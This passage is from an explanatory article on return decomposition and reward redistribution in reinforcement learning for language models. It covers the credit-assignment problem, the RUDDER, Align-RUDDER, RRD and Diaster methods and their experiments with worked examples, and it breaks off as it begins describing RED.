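# Return decomposition and the redistribution of sequence reward to tokens

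## Why split one score for a whole response among its tokens?

Return decomposition is a technique for handling late rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A program may make thousands of choices before it receives a single reward, and that reward alone doesn't show which choices mattered. A return-decomposition method predicts the reward from the whole sequence and splits the prediction into contributions from individual steps. Training can then give each step its own share of the reward instead of giving it all at the end. This is called reward redistribution.

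Large language models have the same problem. They generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but during reinforcement learning a finished response usually gets a single sequence score, however long it is.

The problem goes back at least to 1961, when Marvin Minsky asked how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define credit assignment as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because one score per response would be enough if experience were unlimited.

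### Writing as a sequence of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning to text, researchers describe generation as a Markov decision process, a formal model made of states, actions, transitions and rewards. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set it up in the usual way:

- The state $s_t$ is the prefix, i.e. the prompt together with the response so far.
- The action $a_t$ is the next token, from a fixed vocabulary.
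- The transition appends that token to the prefix. The only randomness is in the model's own sampling.
- The reward $r_t$ is zero after every token except the last, when the sequence score $R$ arrives.

The language model is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. Given a prefix, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes its parameters $\theta$. One response is one episode, which ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or, in *Hista and Numca* (2026), also when it reaches a length limit. The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode. Only one of these rewards can be nonzero, so the return here equals the sequence score.

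In other areas of reinforcement learning, later rewards often count for less than earlier ones, but language-model training almost never uses this discounting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score is for the complete response, so there is no reason to give early tokens a smaller share of it.

*From r to Q* (2024) compares the token-level view with one that treats the entire response as a single action, which leaves nothing to split. The token-level view allows rewards for individual tokens but doesn't provide them.

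### Where the sequence score comes from

One common source is a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score responses. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into one number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, with a record of which one a person chose ($y_c$) and which they rejected ($y_r$). The model of the person's choice is

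$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding five points to every response to a prompt would change nothing. This is a little awkward for anyone who wants to divide a score into shares, because the shares have to add up to a number whose zero is arbitrary.

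For mathematics and similar tasks, an answer checker can score the response instead. It compares the final answer with a known correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Many systems also give the model a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference copy of itself. This penalty is a token-level reward, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it carries no information about how to raise the score. The formulas below leave out this penalty.

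### From the score to an update

Training aims to maximise $J(\theta)$, the expected return. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of $J$ comes out with one term per token. This is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is that token's credit. A positive value raises the token's probability and a negative value lowers it.

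The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the return. A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that token to the end, works just as well and is often less noisy. With text, all the reward comes at the end, so the reward-to-go from every token equals the return $R$.

A baseline does help. This is a quantity $b(s_t)$ that may depend on the prefix but not on the token chosen next, and training subtracts it from the return. The expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one and a push that is equal for all of them cancels. A natural baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the return that the policy can expect on average if it carries on from this prefix. What remains after subtracting a baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better an action or a response did than the baseline expected. The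 exact advantage of a token is

$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Before the last token $r_t$ is zero, so a token's advantage is simply the change it makes to the expected score.

Suppose a prompt asks for 6 × 7 and a checker pays 1 for "42" and 0 for anything else. The model writes three tokens: an opener ("So" or "Well"), a number, and a closing mark (a full stop or an exclamation mark). It picks either opener and either mark with equal probability, and it gets the number right a quarter of the time whatever the opener. Its expected score at the start is therefore 0.25. For the sampled response "So 42." the quantities are:

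| Token | Reward | Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go minus a baseline of 0.25 | Exact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 42 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| . | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The opener left the expected score at 0.25. The number raised it to 1, and the full stop left it there.

Uniform credit gives all three tokens the same score, here 0.75. That is wrong for two of the tokens in this response, but it is right on average over many responses. "So" gets 0.75 in the quarter of cases where "42" follows and −0.25 in the rest, which averages to zero. The full stop after "42" always gets 0.75, but an exclamation mark there would get 0.75 too, so on average neither becomes more likely. The number gets exactly its advantage, whether it is right or wrong.

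Uniform credit adds noise. The true credit for "So" is zero, but its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.43, which falls only to about 0.11 after averaging over sixteen responses that begin with "So". In any single batch, training will therefore make that opener more or less likely by chance.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms apply these formulas in practice. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value of every prefix, and uses those predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. It also clips the update, so that a token stops contributing to the gradient from a batch once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours.

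Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to train one that is accurate at each token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage,

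$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. If eight attempts at 6 × 7 include two correct ones, each token of a correct attempt gets about 1.73 and each token of a wrong attempt about −0.58.

GRPO is thus uniform credit with some rescaling, which changes how much different prompts and tokens count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Standard GRPO also averages over the length of each response, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. The claim that uniform credit is right on average therefore holds exactly for the plain policy gradient with a proper baseline, but only roughly for GRPO.

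### How much the noise matters

Giving every token the same credit becomes a bigger problem mainly as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical responses at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Under uniform credit, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions. Zhang judges that one shared advantage still works reasonably well for single responses, which have few critical decisions, but breaks down when a model acts over dozens of turns. In that setting, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as all the correct actions after it.

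Most of what a model writes seems to deserve credit close to zero. Kazemnejad and colleagues took a set of competition problems and estimated the chance of eventual success before and after each reasoning step. Most steps changed it little or not at all.

PPO's critic gives each token its own advantage, which in principle solves the problem. The same team tested how well it does this in a 7-billion-parameter model. They took five possible next steps from the same starting point, estimated the true value of each by running 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic ranked the best one first. For most of training it did barely better than chance, which may be why GRPO loses so little by dropping the critic. The team instead sampled nine new continuations from each intermediate point and used their average score as its value. This works because feeding a text's prefix back into the model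 returns it to that earlier state. The 7-billion-parameter model then matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and a smaller model did so in about a third, even though each training step took up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller.

These results come from two modest models on school and competition mathematics. They are fairly good evidence that better credit is worth having, but not that splitting a score works, because the method reruns the policy instead. Splitting is appealing because a reward model has to process the response anyway. If its internal workings already show which tokens mattered, token-level credit might take much less computation than generating thousands of extra continuations.

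### Attribution and credit assignment

That "if" runs together two questions. One is what a network's output depended on. The other is which choices changed the expected reward.

Attribution methods are used to answer the question about the network. Lundstrom (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describes them as indicating how much each input contributed to a model's outputs, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) similarly describes attributing a network's prediction to its inputs. A reward model's inputs are the tokens of the prompt and the finished response, and each token gets a number. These numbers don't depend on the policy, so they would be the same if a different language model had written the same words.

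Credit assignment has to account for the policy, because a token's advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point and how it would have continued. In Zhang's formulation, one restores the state just before the choice, continues once from the actual token and once from an alternative, keeps everything downstream under the same rules, and takes the average difference in return. Using a different alternative or a different way of continuing defines a different quantity. Zhang warns against combining predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified number called "credit".

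In the 6 × 7 example the two questions have the same answer, "42", but it is easy to find cases where their answers differ. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a solution with a single critical step. Once the model has written that step, it always goes on to solve the problem. The step therefore has a large advantage, while the final-answer tokens have an advantage of about zero because success was already certain. But the checker compares only the final answer, so even a perfect attribution of its score would give all the credit to the final-answer tokens and none to the critical step.

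A reward model that takes in the whole text is a less extreme case, and its attributions may track credit better. Chan and colleagues argue that tokens more relevant to the reward prediction should get a proportionally larger share of the reward. Using attribution to assign credit depends on this assumption, which needs testing.

### The families of methods

This line of work starts with RUDDER (2018), which moves a delayed reward back to the action that caused it. Prefix-scoring methods use the differences between the scores of successive prefixes. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes RED as one of these methods. Attention-based methods calculate each token's share of the score from the reward model's attention weights, and gradient-based methods use the model's derivatives. Removal methods take out tokens and measure the change in the score.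 Shapley-value methods use a rule for fair division from cooperative game theory.

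## How does RUDDER move a delayed reward to the action that caused it?

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", started this line of work. It was designed for games and simulated tasks, not text, to speed up learning when the reward arrives long after the action that earned it.

RUDDER starts from the action value $q(s,a)$, the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. There are two standard ways to estimate it. Monte Carlo methods average the returns that followed the action, so each estimate includes noise from everything else that happened before the episode ended. Uniform credit has the same weakness. Temporal-difference methods adjust each estimate towards the estimate at the next step, so information about a late reward travels back slowly. RUDDER proves that the number of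 updates temporal-difference learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. Under Monte Carlo, the number of estimates that a late reward makes noisy can also grow exponentially.

RUDDER changes the reward to make action values easier to estimate. If each step's reward already included any later reward the step causes, a learner could estimate an action's value by averaging its immediate rewards and ignoring the rest of the episode.

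### Return equivalence

Changing the rewards can change which behaviour is best, so the theory first defines a class of changes that leave the best behaviour the same. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every sequence of states and actions. A reward redistribution is a fixed procedure that spreads each sequence's return along that sequence without changing the total, so it always produces a strictly return-equivalent process.

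The original and redistributed processes have the same optimal policies (Theorem 1). An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The redistributed rewards only have to sum to the original return. Leaving the whole reward at the last step meets this condition, as does adding a million to the first step's reward and subtracting it from the second's. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to expect faster learning, and the rest of the theory is about which permitted splits would speed up learning.

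### Making the expected future reward zero

Let $\rho_t$ be the redistributed reward for step $t$ in an episode of $T$ steps. The central quantity is the reward that a policy can still expect after that step:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \rho_k \,\Big|\, s_t, a_t\right].$$

In the new process, an action's value is its expected immediate reward plus $\kappa_t$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if $\kappa_t$ is zero at every step before the last. The action value is then the mean of the immediate reward, so an agent can learn it just by averaging those rewards.

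Theorem 2 identifies the redistributions with this property. It covers tasks where the whole reward comes at the end, and redistributed rewards that depend only on the current and the preceding state and action. Such a redistribution is optimal for a given policy exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t] = q(s_t,a_t) - q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the action value in the original process, and is zero before the first step by convention. Each step should receive a reward equal to the change it makes to the expected return.

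One direction of the proof starts from the formula. The original reward arrives only at the end, so the action value at one step is the average of the possible action values at the next. The difference between consecutive action values is therefore zero on average, and so is any sum of later differences, which gives $\kappa_t = 0$. The other direction starts from $\kappa_t = 0$. If the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is zero, those received so far must add up to the expected return, $q(s_t,a_t)$. Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives the formula.

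Theorem 3 adds that under an optimal redistribution the expected immediate reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_t \mid s_t,a_t] = q(s_t,a_t) - \psi(s_t),$$

where $\psi(s_t)$ is the average of the previous step's action value, given the current state. This offset doesn't depend on the action, so it works like a baseline, and every action keeps its original advantage.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. RUDDER proves that such a reward generally can't make $\kappa_t$ zero everywhere. Its formula therefore also uses the preceding step, and the paper works with "sequence-Markov" processes, whose transitions are Markov but whose rewards may depend on the past. Text doesn't have this problem because the prefix already contains the preceding step.

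### A key at the third step

Suppose an episode has four steps. At the third, the policy takes a key with probability ½, and a reward of 1 comes at the end only if it did. Nothing else matters. The action values and their differences are:

| Step | Action value if the key is taken | Redistributed reward | Action value if it isn't | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
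| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, matching the original returns. After the first or second step, the remaining reward is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so its expected value is zero. After the third step, the remaining reward is zero. The 0.5 at the first step is the policy's average return, which every episode receives whatever happens in it.

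With the original reward, the reward-to-go from step 2 is 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, although step 2 has no effect. After redistribution, the immediate reward at step 2 is exactly 0 in every episode. A learner avoids this noise only if it uses the immediate reward alone. If it adds up the redistributed rewards from step 2 to the end, it gets +0.5 or −0.5, which is just as noisy as before. Ignoring the later rewards is correct only when their expectation is zero, so $\kappa_t$ also measures the error from ignoring them. For imperfect redistributions, RUDDER describes ways to estimate $\kappa_t$ and correct for it.

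The optimal redistribution also depends on the policy. Once the policy takes the key 90% of the time, the redistributed rewards become 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0 with the key and 0.9, 0, −0.9, 0 without it. A redistribution that was optimal early in training is therefore no longer optimal later, although by Theorem 1 it still doesn't change which policies are best.

When the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as with an answer checker, each step after the first receives the change in the probability of success. In language generation, the preceding action value is the value of the current prefix, so the optimal redistributed reward for every token after the first equals its exact advantage. In the 6 × 7 example, "So" would get 0.25, "42" would get 0.75 and the full stop would get 0. PPO uses its critic to estimate the same quantities, but RUDDER estimates them differently.

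### The algorithm

True action values are unknown, so RUDDER learns to predict the return and uses the changes in its prediction. The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. Learned gates control what enters those cells. The procedure is a loop:

1. The policy plays episodes. A buffer keeps those whose returns the LSTM predicted badly, so that rare successes come up often in training.
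2. The LSTM trains on these episodes to predict the final return at every step, from what has happened so far.
3. Each step receives the difference between the prediction after it and the prediction before it.
4. A correction at the end pays whatever is needed to make the total equal the actual return.
5. The policy trains on the new rewards, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the predictions in a successful key episode are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The steps receive 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0. These rewards add up to 0.2 less than the true return, and that difference is the correction. In some experiments the team spread the correction evenly over the steps, which here would give 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05.

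The correction keeps the total reward right however bad the predictor is, but it can't assign credit to the action that caused the reward. If the LSTM outputs 0.5 at every step of every key episode, the first step always receives 0.5, and the correction is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. The difference in reward between success and failure still arrives at the end, so the original delay remains.

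Arjona-Medina and colleagues accept that RUDDER's LSTM is a kind of value function, but they use the differences between its consecutive predictions because these become useful before the predictions themselves do. Returns are hard to predict at the start of an episode and much easier to predict near the end. Large errors at the end train the LSTM to remember key events from earlier, and its prediction then jumps at those events even if the predicted return is wrong. The team had first tried using an LSTM directly as a value function, and failed. They report that when RUDDER had already solved one of their tasks, the LSTM's errors were still too large for learning from its values.

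### Three ways to measure a contribution

Prediction differences are one of three methods that the team considered for splitting the predicted return:

- **Prediction differences** compare the outputs for two consecutive prefixes.
- **Integrated gradients** moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the actual sequence, adds up the network's derivatives along the way, and multiplies each input's sum by how far that input moved.
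- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts with the output and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, until the whole amount has reached the inputs.

All three methods divide an output among its inputs. RUDDER does not use the plain gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a slight change in an input, because an action can be essential to a prediction even if changing it slightly has no effect.

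The RUDDER paper prefers prediction differences for two reasons. First, the other two methods process the complete sequence, so the reward for a step depends on what happened after it. The same action in the same situation then gets different rewards in different episodes, which adds variance. With integrated gradients, the variance can be larger than in the original problem. Second, two consecutive predictions contain nearly the same guess about the future, so if that guess is wrong by the same amount in both, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

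Using prediction differences requires the network to predict the final return from every incomplete sequence, whereas the other methods only need a good prediction for the complete one. This matters when choosing a method for an existing reward model, because standard reward models learn from finished responses.

### Explaining away

Even when a network predicts the return perfectly, attributing its prediction to individual steps can credit the wrong one. Suppose the state in the key example includes a flag for whether the program holds the key. The last state then contains everything needed to predict the return, so the network can use the flag there without using the step where it changed. If it does, the attribution gives the last state all the credit and the third step none. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, because the later state makes the action that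 caused the reward redundant for the prediction.

In a Markov decision process, the final reward can depend only on the last state and action, so the last state must record everything earlier that affects that reward. An LSTM could therefore predict the return from the last state and action without remembering earlier steps. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. A flag that records whether the agent has a key, for example, then appears only at the step where it changes, and the LSTM has to remember that step to predict the return. For Atari games, RUDDER uses the pixel differences between consecutive frames, together with the current frame.

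The remedy assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that no later one repeats information from an earlier one. In text, the difference between two consecutive prefixes is just the new token, so a network that reads one token at a time already receives differences. These differences aren't independent, because later tokens often restate earlier results. For example, the last line of a solution may repeat a number that the model worked out twenty lines before, and a network could predict the score from that line alone.

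Training the network to predict the return at every step helps, because a network that predicts it well only at the final step will make large errors on all the earlier prefixes. In the Atari experiments, the main term of the LSTM's loss was its error at the final step. Smaller terms penalised errors at every step and trained the network to predict its own output ten steps ahead. These terms were meant to make the LSTM detect important events as early as possible.

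### Why feedforward predictors create spurious rewards

Prediction differences would also work with a feedforward network, which has no memory and estimates the expected return afresh from each state and action, but the RUDDER team advises against using one. In the key example, the true action value is 0.5 after both of the first two steps. If a feedforward network predicts 0.55 and then 0.47, the second step receives a reward of −0.08, although the true difference is zero. The prediction errors are small, but they account for the entire reward.

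An LSTM is less prone to this. Its memory stays the same unless an input gives strong evidence that the expected return has changed, so by default it assigns no reward to a step. It can also reuse stored information instead of estimating everything again. Its errors tend to be similar at consecutive steps. Predictions of 0.55 and 0.55 are no more accurate than 0.55 and 0.47 in this case, but they give the second step the correct reward of zero.

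A predictor used for redistribution therefore needs errors that match at neighbouring steps, as well as a low average error. Even with an LSTM, Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistribution may introduce "disturbing spurious reward signals". They add that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time. They also note that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

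### Experiments on artificial tasks

The team designed three main tasks, each to expose a weakness in a rival approach. Across 100 trials, they counted how many episodes each method needed to learn the task, which usually meant earning 90% of the best possible return.

In the first task, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid can walk to a bomb and defuse it. Defusing the bomb gives a large reward half the time, but only at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb brings a small immediate penalty, and each step away brings a small immediate reward. This is hard for temporal-difference methods because the immediate rewards lead the agent away from the bomb, while the large reward comes late. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every other method tested, at every delay.

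The second task has only one choice that matters, at the very start. After that, random events add or subtract large amounts that have nothing to do with the choice, which makes Monte Carlo estimates noisy. The mean numbers of episodes were:

| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
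| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changes with the delay. The paper describes RUDDER's lead over Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, as exponential, but the numbers grow more slowly than that over this range. Exponential growth would raise Q-learning's count by the same percentage for each equal increase in delay, but going from a delay of 10 to 15 raised it by 74%, while going from 30 to 35 raised it by 25%.

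The third task compares RUDDER with potential-based shaping, which adds to each reward the change in some function of the state. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50 immediately. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,000 to 1,200 episodes, the best shaping variant about 36,000, and Q-learning about 187,000. The team left Monte Carlo out of this comparison and notes in the appendix that it solves the task very fast. The result is therefore evidence against methods that pass information back step by step, but it provides little evidence of RUDDER's lead over simple averaging of returns.

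All three tasks are small enough for a table of action values, and each has only one or a few decisions that matter, but the results show that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold.

### Atari games

A harder test used 52 Atari games. The team added RUDDER to a version of PPO, kept the settings they had tuned for PPO alone, and trained on 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final score was higher on 29 games and lower on 23.

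These are narrow margins. Fifty-two tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 29 to 23 about half the time, and at least as unevenly as 32 to 20 about one time in eight. But many Atari games give rewards soon after the action, so there is little delay for RUDDER to remove. The team picked out four games with long delays where high scores depend on learning from the delayed reward. RUDDER's final scores were much higher on all four. The table also includes three games where it did worse.

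| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 |

Bowling gives a reward only at the end of a turn, which can take more than 200 frames. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest it rewarded surfacing to refill oxygen, and in Venture it rewarded approaching the treasure.

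The team traced most of the failures to the LSTM. In Hero it produced spurious rewards, and the final score fell by more than half. In Double Dunk the problem was explaining away, and in Q*bert the LSTM had overfitted to the first levels. So both theoretical problems occurred in practice.

This happened despite a safeguard. The team mixed two advantages, one from the original reward and one from the redistributed reward, and gave the second more weight when the LSTM predicted the final return well. If the LSTM's error was above 20% of the maximum, the redistributed reward had no influence. But the safeguard checks only the final prediction, and a network can predict the total correctly while dividing it badly among the actions.

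### Align-RUDDER

An LSTM needs many examples, including successful ones, but in a hard task a program may almost never succeed by itself. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from a few demonstrations of success and replaces the LSTM with a technique that biologists use to compare proteins.

The method first groups changes of state into a small number of event types, such as obtaining a certain tool, so that each demonstration becomes a string of events. An alignment program then aligns the strings so that matching events share a column, with a larger bonus for matching rare events. The alignment reveals which events recur across demonstrations, just as aligning protein sequences reveals the working parts that stay similar across species. It also produces a profile that can score any new string. As in RUDDER, each step receives the change in score from one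 prefix to the next, and a correction at the end preserves the total reward.

The team tested whether the reward reached the right steps in a simple environment where the program must pick up a key and then open a chest, so the important steps are known. They trained alignment and RUDDER's own LSTM predictor on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They counted a step as detected if its redistributed reward was above the average for its sequence, which is a lenient criterion. With so little training data, alignment detected 96% of the key events and the LSTM detected 46%. In the video game Minecraft, Align-RUDDER occasionally mined a diamond, a task with a long chain of prerequisites.

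The method assumes that all the demonstrations follow the same underlying strategy. This is reasonable for mining a diamond but much less so for a language model's answers, since two good responses to one prompt may have few events in common.

### Fitting the total doesn't determine the parts

A simpler approach drops the sequence predictor. It trains a function $\hat r(s,a)$ to give every step its own reward, so that the rewards add up to the return:

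$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right].$$

This is least-squares return decomposition. Its appeal is that the fitted rewards are already the redistribution, with no need for attribution afterwards. The problem is that the data contain only totals. Take any rewards that fit a sequence, and add numbers $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$ that sum to zero. The new rewards fit just as well:

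$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat r_t + \delta_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t = R.$$

Fixing only the sum of the $T$ rewards leaves $T-1$ of them free, or 499 for a response of 500 tokens. In a successful key episode, the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 have zero error, and so do 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3, −3, 1, 0, because each sequence sums to 1.

Using one function for all sequences limits how each total can be divided, because the same action in the same state must get the same reward wherever it occurs. If states recur in many combinations, we can infer a lot about the individual rewards from the totals. But even unlimited data may not determine those rewards uniquely. When each action leads to a definite next state, we can add to each reward the change in any function of the state that is zero at the start and the end. These changes sum to zero over every sequence, so the totals stay the same.

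Language generation is close to the worst case because a long prefix rarely occurs in more than one response. A flexible enough network could reproduce every total reward in its training data while placing the reward almost anywhere in each response. In practice, the network's design and training determine which of the splits that fit the totals equally well it learns.

Every split with the right totals is return-equivalent to the original process, so Theorem 1 doesn't help to choose between them either. This includes the split 0, 0, 0, 1, which leaves the reward where it was.

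### Uniform and randomized redistribution

*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the least-squares objective ill-posed because there are far fewer returns than steps, and notes that a solution can fit the returns and still be of little use for training a policy. Its method selects one solution by preferring to split the return evenly across steps.

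*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) introduces IRCR, the extreme case of an even split. IRCR labels every step of an episode with that episode's return and learns no reward function. A state and action that occur in many episodes end up with the average return of those episodes, so steps that are common in good episodes look better than steps that are common in bad ones. This overlap between episodes is the only source of information about which steps matter. In text, where long prefixes rarely recur, the method would come close to uniform credit. Although the method is simple, Ren and colleagues describe it as the best earlier method on their benchmarks.

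Randomized return decomposition (RRD) lies between IRCR and least squares. It picks $K$ of the $T$ steps at random, adds up their rewards, multiplies by $T/K$ and fits the result to the return. The original purpose was to save computation on long episodes. But Ren and colleagues proved that the sampling also changes the objective. The expected loss is the least-squares loss plus a penalty, which for each sequence is

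$$T^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the rewards within the sequence. With $K=T$ the penalty disappears and only least squares remains. With $K=1$, and episodes of equal length, the best solution is IRCR's average return divided by $T$. The effect is easy to see in a successful key episode with $K=2$:

| Rewards for the four steps | Error in the total | Penalty |
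|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, −3, 1, 0 | 0 | 25 |

The penalty is useful because it rules out the split in the last row. But it is the same whether the reward is assigned to the key or left at the end, and it is lowest for the even split. It measures smoothness, which has no connection with which step caused the reward. Only comparisons between episodes with and without the key can move the solution towards the third step.

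The team tested RRD on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots that learn to move. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, the learner received only the total reward at the end, and $K$ was 64. Over 30 runs per task, RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR and reached better policies. A version without the penalty did worse on most tasks, so the preference for smooth rewards contributed to RRD's success. Larger values of $K$ generally worked better, but raising it above 64 helped little. The team attributes RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting returns over long episodes and to its need for fresh data from the current policy.

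*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) later used the same loss with dialogue agents.

### Cutting episodes in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, combine the two approaches. In their view, RUDDER models the sequence well but pays too little attention to dividing the return, while least squares divides the return but ignores the order of events. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network $\hat R$ to score both pieces so that the scores add up:

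$$\hat R(\text{steps } 1 \text{ to } c) + \hat R(\text{steps } c+1 \text{ to } T) \approx R.$$

Each step's reward is then the score of the episode through that step minus the score through the previous step. RUDDER also uses the difference between successive predictions, but trains its predictor differently. A second network learns the average difference for each state and action, so that the final reward no longer depends on the earlier steps. Removing this network lowered performance in all four tasks where this was tested.

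The cuts add constraints but don't uniquely determine each piece's score. In the key example, a cut after step 2 allows the first piece to score 0.5 and the second 0.5 or −0.5, but it also allows the first to score 0 and the second 1 or 0. The team's theory allows for this ambiguity. They prove that if the fit is good and the return really is a sum of step rewards, the new action values differ from the true ones by approximately an amount that depends only on the state. Such an offset doesn't affect which action is best. As in Theorem 1, though, the guarantee is for the sum of all future rewards, and the immediate reward alone may still be misleading.

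Performance depended heavily on the number of cuts. With no cuts, the network only learns to predict the return, and with a cut after every step, the method becomes least squares. Neither extreme performed acceptably on the four tasks tested, and one or five cuts worked best. In the main comparison, on seven MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven and learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most.

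The MuJoCo results for RRD and Diaster may not carry over to text. The experimenters took tasks that already have a reward at every step, mostly for moving forward, and gave the agent only the sum. A correct decomposition therefore exists, and it depends only on the current state and action. In Lin and colleagues' plots, the learned rewards rose almost perfectly with the robots' forward movement. The score of a written answer is not usually a sum of hidden rewards for its tokens. One wrong line can make a proof worthless, however good the other lines are, so these methods may have no comparable step rewards to recover.

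## What happens when every partial response is scored and the differences are paid out?

RUDDER's prediction differences require only a prediction of the final score after every token, not hidden token rewards that add up to that score. The reward model already used in language-model training looks able to supply these predictions. When it is built on a language model, it reads text from left to right, so its representation of each token depends only on the text up to that point. The layer that turns the last token's representation into the sequence score can also be applied to every earlier token's, so one pass through a response gives a score for every prefix.

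### RED

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use these numbers directly. If $R(x,y_{\le t})$ is the reward model's output after token $t$ of a response to prompt $x$, that token's reward is

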